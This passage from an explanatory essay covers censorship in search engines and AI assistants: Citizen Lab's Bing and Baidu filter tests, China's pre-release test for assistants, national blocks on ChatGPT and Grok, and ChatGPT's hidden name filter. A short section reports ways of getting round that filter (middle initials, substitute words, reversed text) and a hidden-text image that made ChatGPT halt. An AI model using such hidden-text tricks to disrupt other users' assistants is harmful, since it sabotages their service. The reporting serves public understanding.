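A search can return no results because a filter removed them or because no matching page exists. To distinguish the two, Citizen Lab wrote searches that should return results whatever text it was testing. On Bing, for example, it searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the test text. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft", so getting no results meant that the test text had triggered a filter.

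The filter often limited results to approved sites, mostly state-approved news outlets, instead of returning an empty list. To detect this, Citizen Lab repeated the search on microsoft.com alone, a site unlikely to have such approval. If that search returned nothing, the software removed part of the test text and searched again until it had isolated the word or combination of words that triggered the filter. It then retested each finding over several hours because the search engines sometimes behaved inconsistently.

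Citizen Lab applied this method to 505,903 words and phrases from censorship lists that researchers had already found in other Chinese products, and discovered 60,774 different rules. The total covers seven of the eight platforms, because Douyin blocked the testing, and includes rules about pornography, drugs and gambling as well as politics.

The comparison between Baidu and Bing depends on what one counts:

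| Measure | Baidu | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Names restricted, out of 18,863 well-known people | 219 | 189 |
| Rules limiting results that contain the character 习 (Xi) | 559 | 1 |
| Approved sites found, out of 326 tested | 70 or 301, depending on the search | 92 |
| Estimated effect on political and religious pages | Smaller | Larger |
| Estimated effect on all pages | Slightly larger | Slightly smaller |

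The character 习 is the surname of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Baidu's 559 rules covered particular insults, misspellings and puns on his name. Bing's one rule covered every search containing the character, so it restricted more searches than all of Baidu's rules together. It also caught searches for the actress Xi Xue, who has the same surname. The character is also part of the everyday Chinese word for studying, but the rule may have had exceptions, because the surrounding characters sometimes affected Bing's filter.

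Citizen Lab estimated the effect of each rule by using Bing's unfiltered Canadian version to count the web pages that contained the rule's words. It then added up the counts for each search engine. By this measure, Bing restricted more political and religious material than Baidu, while Baidu restricted more material about sex, crime and illegal goods. Sogou restricted the most overall.

The measure is rough because it counts pages rather than the searches people make, and it counts a page once for each rule the page matches. This probably exaggerates the effect of Baidu's hundreds of overlapping rules about Xi, which makes Bing's higher political score more convincing. But a few very broad rules could account for much of Bing's score, and Microsoft could change those quickly.

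Like Google in 2006, Microsoft had good reason to remove too much. One broad rule is also much easier to maintain than 559 precise ones, because people keep inventing new puns.

Microsoft told Fox News that it had "not yet been able to fully analyze the findings" and was contacting Citizen Lab for more information. Fox News opened its report by claiming that Bing restricted results more than any other platform. That claim goes well beyond Citizen Lab's findings, in which Weibo had the highest overall score.

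To Microsoft's credit, Bing was the only one of the eight platforms in Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* whose measured filtering applied only to users in mainland China. The Chinese companies applied their rules to everyone. On other occasions, though, Microsoft had failed to keep its Chinese filtering inside China.

### Chinese restrictions outside China

In February 2014 GreatFire reported that Bing was giving people in the United States filtered results when they searched in Chinese. The *Guardian* searched for Bo Xilai, a senior official whom China had imprisoned for corruption, in both Chinese and English. The first Chinese result was Baidu's encyclopedia, and the first page had no Western news reports. The first English result was Wikipedia, followed by the *New York Times*, the BBC and the *Financial Times*.

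Microsoft said an error had caused Bing to show a Chinese removal notice on some searches, but that the results were unaltered outside China. GreatFire's *No error here* disputed this and linked to a search for which Bing displayed only the notice.

*Bing Needs to Explain Its Search Algorithms* describes another possible cause of the results for Bo. Search engines are designed to rank useful pages highly, and a page that the firewall blocks is of no use to someone in China. If most people searching Bing in Chinese are in China, the software may learn to rank blocked sites lower for everyone who searches in Chinese, including someone in Chicago. Microsoft would then be spreading the effects of Chinese censorship without applying any Chinese rule abroad. This could plausibly explain a skewed ranking, but not an empty page with a legal notice.

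A clearer case came on 4 June 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Bing showed no images to people in the United States and elsewhere who searched for "tank man", the unidentified man photographed standing in front of a column of tanks near the square in 1989. It suggested that they check their spelling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024).

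WTOP (2021) reported that Microsoft blamed "accidental human error" and that the photographs returned within hours of reporters contacting the company. Microsoft did not say what the error was. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had accidentally applied its Chinese blacklist worldwide, according to Neowin's summary of the investigation.

If so, the incident shows how easily a shared system can cause leakage. Bing's software serves many countries and has to check a user's location before deciding whether to apply the Chinese list. Even if the list is exactly what Chinese officials want and the software works perfectly, one wrong setting can still hide the photographs from people in Chicago. The mistake can also spread to other search engines. DuckDuckGo, which licenses results from Microsoft, had the same problem that day, according to The Business Standard's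 *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images*.

### Missing suggestions in North America

An empty results page on the anniversary of a massacre attracts reporters, but people are much less likely to notice a missing search suggestion. In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, a study for Citizen Lab, Knockel and Ruan (2022) looked for missing suggestions in China, the United States and Canada.

They collected names from Wikipedia biographies viewed at least 1,000 times in a month, which gave them 7,186 names in Chinese characters and 97,698 in English letters. In December 2021 they typed each name into Bing in three ways: without its last letter, in full, and in full with a space after it. They counted a name as censored if none of the suggestions contained it and people in that region had searched for it at least 35 times in the previous six months, because Bing would normally suggest a name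 that popular.

In the English-language version for the United States, 32 names in Chinese characters met this test. Thirty belonged to people who were politically sensitive in China, such as party leaders. Knockel and Ruan compared these with 120 randomly chosen names that Bing did suggest, of which only 11 were political.

They then used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely such a large difference would be if political names were no more likely to be missing than others. The probability was about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Of the censored names, 93.8% were political, which Vice misreported as Bing censoring 93.8% of the political names.

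The evidence for names in English letters was less clear at first. Most of the names missing from Bing's suggestions belonged to people connected with pornography, and others, such as Dick Cheney's, contained a word that Bing filtered. Only 11 of the 641 missing names were politically sensitive in China, compared with one of 120 names that Bing did suggest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

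Knockel and Ruan therefore looked only at Chinese names written in English letters, which also ruled out the possibility that Bing was bad at suggesting such names. All eight names that Bing did not suggest were political, compared with 18 of the 120 that it did. If Bing had been no more likely to leave out political names than others, the probability of this result would have been about one in a million.

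Knockel and Ruan chose the threshold of 35 searches partly because the missing names above it tended to have an obvious reason for censorship, which could exaggerate the pattern. But they applied the same threshold to the comparison names, and the choice is unlikely to have produced differences this large.

Microsoft said it had fixed a "misconfiguration" that hid some suggestions from a small number of users. It could not reproduce the other examples, and pointed out that a missing suggestion does not prove that Bing has blocked it. The day after Microsoft replied, Knockel and Ruan tested all 366 possible dates, from "january first" onwards. In the American version of Bing, "june fourth" was the only date missing from the suggestions in all three tests.

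The researchers could not establish why names were missing from Bing's American suggestions. Across 41 versions of Bing, the American suggestions for names in English letters closely resembled those in the version for English searches in China and differed from those everywhere else. The two versions may therefore have shared data. Bing bases its suggestions partly on what people search for, so censorship in China could have made some names look unpopular. That might explain why a dissident's name was missing, but not why Xi Jinping's was, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for him. The censored names also changed over time, which suggests an accident more than a deliberate policy of censoring Americans.

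The suggestions were also missing from the Windows Start menu's search box, Microsoft's Edge browser and DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo told Vice that it had no relationship with the Chinese government and that China had blocked it since 2014 because it refused to censor anything. Even so, when Knockel and Ruan typed "xi" and a space into DuckDuckGo in Canada, it suggested nothing.

Search suggestions can influence what people look for, although a missing suggestion is less serious than a missing page. In China, Bing responded to "Falun Gong" with suggestions such as "Falun Gong dangers" and a question about when the state had banned the "cult". In December 2021 the Chinese government made Microsoft turn off all suggestions in China for 30 days, and Bing recorded no searches for any of these phrases during that time. Bing's data on the phrases were erratic, but the absence of searches suggests that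 Bing had been prompting searches hostile to the movement, not just reflecting what people wanted to know.

Knockel and Ruan concluded that a company cannot offer free expression to some users of a platform while heavily censoring others. They suggested that Microsoft either stop censoring in China or split Bing into two completely separate services. Their conclusion is too sweeping, because Citizen Lab found a year later that the filter on Bing's search results stayed within mainland China. But Microsoft learned of the tank man error from reporters and of the misconfiguration from outside researchers. A company that keeps one system for everyone should at least test for such errors itself.

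### Google's plan to return, and Russia's list

While Microsoft was filtering Bing, Google worked on a new search engine for China that would comply with its censorship laws. The project, code-named Dragonfly, became public in 2018. In one respect Google had a stronger case for offering a filtered search engine than in 2006, because the firewall now blocked its unfiltered one almost completely. But Dragonfly drew wide criticism. Employees wrote to management that they knew too little about the project to judge the ethics of their own work, and human rights groups urged Google to cancel it. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

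Dragonfly never launched, so nobody could compare it with Baidu. Google.cn showed more sensitive material than Baidu in the 2006 tests, but Bing's later record is a reason not to assume that Dragonfly would have done the same.

Russia keeps a register of banned websites and requires search engines to leave them out of their results. Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, connected its system to the register. Google did not, and the authorities fined it. Google then removed many of the listed sites, but it reviewed them itself instead of applying the whole list automatically. The authorities fined it again for the sites it left in its results.

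Google could comply partially in this way because Russia had told it which sites to remove. A company with a list can consider each entry and refuse some. In China, companies largely had to guess what officials wanted, and cautious guessing can produce rules as broad as Bing's. A list does not prevent less visible bias, however. Knockel and Ruan cite research that found Yandex favoured sources friendly to the Russian government, which a user would not discover by comparing its results with the register.

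### Whether users in China were better off with Bing

Bing had users in China who valued it. When it became unreachable there in January 2019, people complained on social media and asked why. Fortune (2019) reported that a technical error, rather than a decision to censor, may have caused the outage. Bing's share of the Chinese search market rose from 6.7% in March 2022 to about 16% two years later, according to the traffic analysis firm Statcounter.

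For most subjects, Shaw's argument is reasonable. Bing restricted slightly less material than Baidu overall, restricted fewer people's names, and never blocked all the results for a name. A rule about Xi Jinping was unlikely to affect a search for a foreign manual or a medical article, and people could use Bing for such searches when Baidu's results were poor.

The argument is much weaker for politics and religion, the subjects that make censorship controversial. Citizen Lab advised people looking for such material that Baidu might be the better choice. Shaw also said that Microsoft censors a result only under "a narrow legal order". That is hard to reconcile with a rule covering every search that contains a common surname, so either the order was not narrow or Microsoft went further than it required.

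A second search engine can help even if it filters more heavily than the first, because the two hide different things. Someone who searches both Baidu and Bing will find at least as much as someone who has only Baidu. The danger is that people use Bing instead of Baidu because they trust an American company to be more open. Neither of Citizen Lab's studies measured how people in China divide their searches between the two, so it is unclear how many gain from having both and how many are misled.

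Bing's notices could have reduced this danger by telling people when to look elsewhere. In 2014 they did mention missing results, though they understated how many. By 2023 Citizen Lab could not rely on a notice to tell whether Bing had limited a search to approved sites, so it had to use its specially written searches. An ordinary user would have seen a normal-looking page of news from Chinese state media.

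In March 2024, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called on Microsoft to consider withdrawing Bing from China (Gallagher, 2024, *US Senator Urges Microsoft to Pull Bing Out of China*). Withdrawal would end Microsoft's part in the censorship, but it would also take a useful search engine away from people who mostly search for things that aren't censored. Microsoft could instead keep Bing available and censor less by replacing its broadest rules with ones no stricter than Baidu's, which the Chinese government already tolerates.

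## 2023 to 2026: governments turn to assistants, and companies comply, block or leave

Google and Microsoft learned largely by guessing and waiting for complaints what Chinese officials wanted hidden. Since 2023, companies have had to show that an AI assistant's answers are acceptable before offering it to the Chinese public. Other governments have intervened less systematically, usually after an assistant offended someone or appeared to break a law.

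### The means governments use

The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts government action into binding rules, non-binding guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Under binding rules, a state can make the provider test its model before release, order it to withhold particular answers later, or block the whole service. Through procurement, a government can refuse to buy assistants that don't meet its terms. Informal influence includes "jaw-boning", when officials press a company without using legal power.

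A measure can belong to more than one of these groups. China's technical standard for assistants is formally non-binding, as the GB/T in its number indicates, but it supports a compulsory registration, so a provider would be unwise to ignore it.

### China's test before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They forbid assistants to produce material that incites subversion or separatism and require them to uphold "core socialist values". They also hold the provider responsible for an answer as its producer, whereas a search company could argue that somebody else had written the pages it listed.

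A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The measures do not apply to services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can legally offer foreigners a less restricted model.

The measures leave the details of testing to technical documents, which Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes as supporting the measures. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an early version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which included guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history. The current national standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity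 Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, such as breach of privacy, copyright infringement and age discrimination. Eight come under the heading of violating socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image".

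Providers must start with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, they check a sample, and they must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. They then filter everything they collect. Finally, people check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

The finished model undergoes three tests. For each, the standard sets the size and subjects of a question bank but does not supply the questions.

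| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers when it should | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions to refuse would presumably include one about how to organise an armed uprising. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. An assistant that declines to discuss Chinese politics would fail, because it has to give acceptable answers to many political questions.

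With samples of 300 questions, a model that would refuse 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse has only slightly better than an even chance of passing. One that would refuse 97% should pass about 98 times in 100. A careful provider will therefore aim well above the required rate, and aim to refuse well below 5% of the questions its model has to answer.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply these numbers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so quickly.

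### How the test differs from removing a page

Unlike an order to remove an existing page, a test before release covers answers to questions that users have not yet asked. The test produces a score for the model but no list of withheld facts. A registration could appear in a transparency report as one government demand, although it may affect millions of answers.

The test has one advantage over the system that Google and Microsoft worked under, in which no official checked whether they were filtering too much. Its 5% limit on unnecessary refusals gives Chinese providers a reason to be more precise. An assistant that refused every question containing the character 习, the way Bing restricted every search containing it, might well fail the test.

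But this limit counts only refusals. A model can pass by answering a question about Chinese history with an official account that leaves out the killings, as long as the tester finds nothing prohibited in the answer. The standard therefore discourages refusals, which users can see, and leaves silent omission as the safer choice on many political subjects. Its transparency rules require the provider to describe the service's limitations in general terms and identify the model it uses, but not to give notice when a restriction has affected an answer.

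The instructions for the two banks of refusal questions do not mention any event or living person, so each provider still has to guess which bank a question about Tiananmen Square belongs in.

Some of the rules concern filters around the model. Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, update it every week, and announce that users who repeatedly enter prohibited material may lose access. The test of acceptable content applies to the model's unfiltered output, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot pass by blocking bad answers before they reach the user. It has to train the model to avoid them, or at least instruct it to.

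This requirement may help explain why DeepSeek's R1 kept its political restrictions when people ran it on their own computers. R1 came out before the current standard took effect, but earlier rules already required much of the same. The standard also requires the test questions to cover every language the service supports. A company that prepares its model to pass China's test in English may therefore also restrict what the model tells users in other countries, even though the law does not require that.

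### Italy and ChatGPT

The first well-known clash between a Western regulator and an assistant was about personal data rather than politics. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*).

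OpenAI, rather than the authority, blocked Italian users by IP address, because it could hardly run ChatGPT for them without processing their data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was deferring to Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Visitors saw a message saying that OpenAI had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante", as reproduced by ISACA, an association of technology auditors. This was clearer than anything google.cn had displayed, since it named the authority. It is also much easier to explain why a whole service is missing than why part of an answer is.

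Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) soon set out the authority's conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, choose a different legal basis for training on users' data, let people object, and offer a way to correct or erase false statements about a person. New users had to declare that they were adults, and OpenAI had to submit a plan for verifying ages. None of these conditions required ChatGPT to express or avoid a political opinion.

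ChatGPT returned on 28 April, and OpenAI said it had met the conditions (Fortune, 2023). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with changes including a privacy notice and a way for users to keep their data out of training. The timing supports this, since OpenAI made the changes within weeks of the demand.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches around ChatGPT's launch and for failing to run an information campaign it had ordered in 2023. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI appealed, and the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March 2026.

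The court held that the Italian authority should have sent the whole case to Ireland, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company with an establishment in one member state deals mainly with that country's regulator over activities that affect several countries. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish regulator recognised one in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Italian authority had argued that it could keep the parts of the case about breaches that had already ended and send Ireland only the part about the continuing one.

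*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, somewhat unfairly accuses the court of erasing the distinction between finished and continuing breaches "without examining it". The judge discussed the distinction and rejected it, partly because the European guidance on moving cases says that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude finished ones. The commentary is more persuasive when it argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, in which case no regulator could punish that conduct.

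The ruling also gives companies under investigation a reason to open an establishment in the EU before regulators reach a decision. A dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. If it opened one, and a regulator recognised it before any of the authorities reached a decision, all the pending cases could fail under the Roman court's reasoning. Italy still bans DeepSeek's service because the company failed to engage with European privacy law.

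### Grok's sexual images

Sexual images led to some of the broadest blocks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to produce sexual images of real women and children. The Philippines soon did the same. According to the newsletter Law4Startups, xAI had restricted image generation to paying subscribers, but the feature was still available in the separate Grok app, and regulators were not satisfied. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company promised further safeguards.

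The case for protecting such images as free expression is weak, but the blocks also took away Grok's written answers. A narrower order could have required xAI to turn off the image feature in those countries. The governments could reply that xAI had already had the chance to do something similar and had offered a paywall instead. Blocking the whole service for a few weeks evidently won more concessions from the company than complaints had.

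### Political answers in India, Turkey and the United States

India's government intervened after a user asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "unreliable" or insufficiently tested AI models to people in India.

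This would have given India something like China's control before release, without China's published test. Technology companies and investors objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission but still made platforms label such models as possibly unreliable. By then the government had shown every provider in the country which sort of answer could cause trouble, and they would remember this even after the rule was gone.

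In July 2025, after an update, Grok produced vulgar insults about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. An Ankara court ordered a block on about fifty of these answers. Grok itself stayed available, although early reports described the order as a ban on the assistant.

The court could be this precise because Grok answers people publicly on X, Musk's social network, where each answer is a post with its own address. The order therefore worked much like removing a web page, and somebody could have counted the items or listed them in an archive. If Grok had given the same answers in private conversations, the court would have had no public posts to identify, and could only have demanded a change to the system or blocked it.

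The United States used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for removing the model.

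The order applies only to what the government buys, so a company can lawfully ignore it and sell to everybody else. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure, for example by showing the agency their system message, which makes the order more open than China's standard. But it is hard to decide what counts as neutral. An official who dislikes an answer can call it ideological, and a company with a large federal contract has a reason to agree. It may also be cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain another for the public, in which case the government's purchasing terms would affect the public too.

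### Pressure that leaves few records

Some American officials have pressed companies without using laws or contracts. In 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote a letter objecting that a chatbot had ranked Trump poorly on antisemitism. He called the ranking "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. No lawsuit followed, but FIRE, an American free speech group, thinks the threat must have put considerable pressure on the company to change its answers. This is plausible but hard to prove. A model's rankings can vary between attempts, so even a changed answer would not show that the letter had worked.

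Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Google's model Gemma had generated false and defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained at a Senate hearing that models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." According to Jacob Mchangama, who directs a free speech research centre, Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, although Blackburn had no power to order a shutdown. Google may have had its own reasons, since it said it had never intended the model for consumers' factual questions.

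The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions, tried to find out how often governments make such demands. In 2026 it sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, asking whether they had tried to obtain users' conversations or to make companies produce or withhold particular answers. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026), written by a member of the board, reports that 15 agencies replied and none supplied the information.

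Most of them said they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny holding any, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. These replies don't show that governments are hiding many demands, since an agency that has never made one would also have nothing to disclose. But India's technology ministry reported having nothing even though it had issued a public advisory to AI companies two years earlier. The ministry may have read the questions narrowly. If so, other agencies may have done the same.

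Asare-Kyei notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of government requests for users' data, but that almost no information is available about the substance of their dealings with governments.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stay out of China

OpenAI and Anthropic have never offered their assistants in mainland China, so unlike Google in 2010, they had no filtered Chinese service to close. They have instead tightened limits on access.

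In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that it would start blocking their connections to its models in July. Its only explanation was that it did not support access from China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own limits to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. It cited national security, arguing that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to assist the Chinese military or to train competing models.

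OpenAI and Anthropic did not present these limits as a refusal to censor. If China abolished its filtering rules, Google's main stated reason for closing google.cn would disappear, but Anthropic's reasons for its limits would remain. Google also tried to keep serving people in China by sending them to an unfiltered site in Hong Kong, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic turn away users in China even if they have got past the firewall. The two companies may be right about the security risks, but they can't claim that the limits give anyone in China more freedom to read.

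Staying away does spare companies some serious problems. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, from a discussion among members of the Global Network Initiative, that people's conversations with an assistant can be more personal than their searches, and that police can ask a company to identify whoever entered a particular prompt. One such request in the United States was narrow and concerned child safety, but a country that imprisons dissidents could use the same technique to identify everyone who had asked about a banned book. Google reduced this danger in China by keeping Gmail's servers elsewhere, but an assistant's provider often stores conversations as part of the service.

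### What a withdrawal can achieve

A company that threatens to leave has leverage only if the government minds losing it. China had Baidu when Google closed google.cn, and it now has many assistants of its own. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Chinese companies quickly offered its customers free use of their models and help with moving, so the state lost nothing it wanted to keep. The Global Network Initiative warns that blanket bans under export controls can speed up the development of local technology and so defeat their own purpose. A single company's withdrawal is a much weaker measure than a national ban, but it gives local competitors the same opportunity.

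Local competitors can't be the whole explanation, though. Italy had no assistant as popular as ChatGPT in April 2023, but OpenAI still made the concessions. It had to consider the rest of Europe, where other regulators were opening investigations, and Italy's demands were fairly easy to meet. Adding a privacy notice is a much smaller concession for a company than giving up political control would be for the Chinese government. Leaving is therefore least likely to change a government's mind where the restriction matters most to it, which is also where the moral case for leaving is strongest.

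That moral case does not depend on leverage, because a company may reasonably refuse to write propaganda even if others will write it. China's test weakens the usual reply, which is that people are better off with a foreign service that filters less than its local rivals, as google.cn did in 2006. Google could show its users more than Baidu did because nobody had set a minimum amount of filtering. A foreign assistant would have to pass the same tests as a Chinese one, with the same required rate of refusals, and compose the acceptable answers itself. It might still be more candid on subjects that the tests cover poorly, but a company could not count on that before entering the market.

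### Why published weights stay behind

OpenAI showed in Italy that the provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from a country within days. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do the same, because anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its own download page and stop releasing new versions, but other people will have copied the weights to their own machines and websites.

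The licence may also prevent a developer from recalling a model. In August 2025 OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them. OpenAI cannot revoke the licence as long as people keep to its terms. People in China can therefore run these two models on their own servers, even though OpenAI blocks developers there from using the models on its servers. The copies will become outdated, which gives OpenAI a little influence over users who want something newer.

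Governments and companies can restrict a service more easily than a model that people have downloaded. Italy can keep DeepSeek from offering its service to Italians, but an Italian company can still run DeepSeek's R1 model on its own computers. Google could close consumer access to Gemma in a day, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

China's standard tries to deal with this for models that companies install on phones and other devices. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the device must check answers against a list of keywords, keep a log and fetch new rules whenever it goes online. This can work for a product that a registered company sells and maintains, but not for model weights on a private computer, which need no activation or internet connection.

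## 2023 to 2026: removing a person from an assistant's answers

In late November 2024, users discovered that whenever ChatGPT was about to write the name David Mayer, it stopped, displayed an error message such as "I'm unable to produce a response", and ended the chat. Within days people had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. This went much further than delisting, because OpenAI was stopping every answer in which one of these names appeared.

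### How outsiders recognised a filter

Zittrain, who had helped to expose Google's French and German filtering in 2002, described his own case in an article for *The Atlantic*, reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). When he asked ChatGPT who had founded the center, it named two of his colleagues but left him out. When he pressed it, it started again but cut out, sometimes just before his name and sometimes a few syllables into it. ChatGPT worked normally if it included his middle initial, or if he told it to write a word such as "banana" in place of his name.

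This behaviour suggested that a separate program was checking the model's text for exact names. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also caused the error. This is consistent with such a check, because the answer would have contained the forbidden name.

The best evidence that OpenAI had not trained its models to avoid the names came from the API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble there. If OpenAI had trained its models to avoid the names, they would probably have avoided them in the API as well as in ChatGPT.

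### Why these names

OpenAI told Zittrain that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. It had added the filter in early 2023 and hardly changed it since.

Hood's name was probably the first that OpenAI blocked. He was an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 it agreed to filter out the false statements. Turley, a law professor, wrote that month that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, had publicised his requests to OpenAI to stop using his personal information. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why it blocked Faber's name.

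ChatGPT could block a person's name without a complaint from them, and complaining did not guarantee a block. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI had checked what ChatGPT said about a few professors and evidently did not like what it found about him. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet ChatGPT still responded to his name when Ars Technica tested it. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* rightly objected that "we know why" in Ars Technica's headline overstated what was known.

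OpenAI never told Turley that it had blocked his name. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asks whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten, and notes that American law has no established precedent for a right to be known. That right would be hard to define, since no assistant can mention everybody. But a company that removes someone from its answers without being asked could at least tell them, and OpenAI could easily have reached both Turley and Zittrain.

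### Other people called David Mayer

OpenAI had lifted the block on "David Mayer" by 3 December and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Before then, Reddit users had speculated that the name referred to an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune. Techdirt thought a theatre historian was more likely, because he had once been confused on terrorist watch lists with a Chechen militant who used the same name. No evidence supports either theory.

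The block affected everyone with that name, whoever it was meant for. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. People could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped for no reason the user could see. A website owner could have prevented ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

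Delisting does not have this side effect. Google could delist a page about Mario Costeja without touching pages about anyone who shared his name.

Zittrain also points out that ChatGPT, unlike search engines, had no equivalent of the Lumen archive, so users had to find the blocked names by trial and error. He wants companies to disclose such interventions and an independent body to keep a record of them. OpenAI could at least publish how many names it blocks and why, without identifying anybody.

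### The complaints in Europe

The most serious European complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his hometown and the number of his sons, so a stranger who checked those details might have believed the rest.

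In March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and train the model further so that it gave accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that noyb attributed this to the assistant's new ability to search the web. The model could now use web pages about Holmen instead of generating a biography from patterns in its training data. But noyb pointed out that the original conversation still existed.

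A complaint from April 2024 concerned a much smaller error, a wrong date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. OpenAI told him it could not prevent ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and, according to heise online, offered only to block certain prompts.

Neither case has led to a ruling. The Austrian authority passed Schrems's complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, where it was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator also took over Holmen's complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

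The Italian authority had gone further in its 2024 decision, finding that OpenAI had broken rules including the one on accuracy (Chiara, 2025). A court in Rome annulled that decision without settling whether an invented story about someone breaks the accuracy rule.

### What regulators say about the weights

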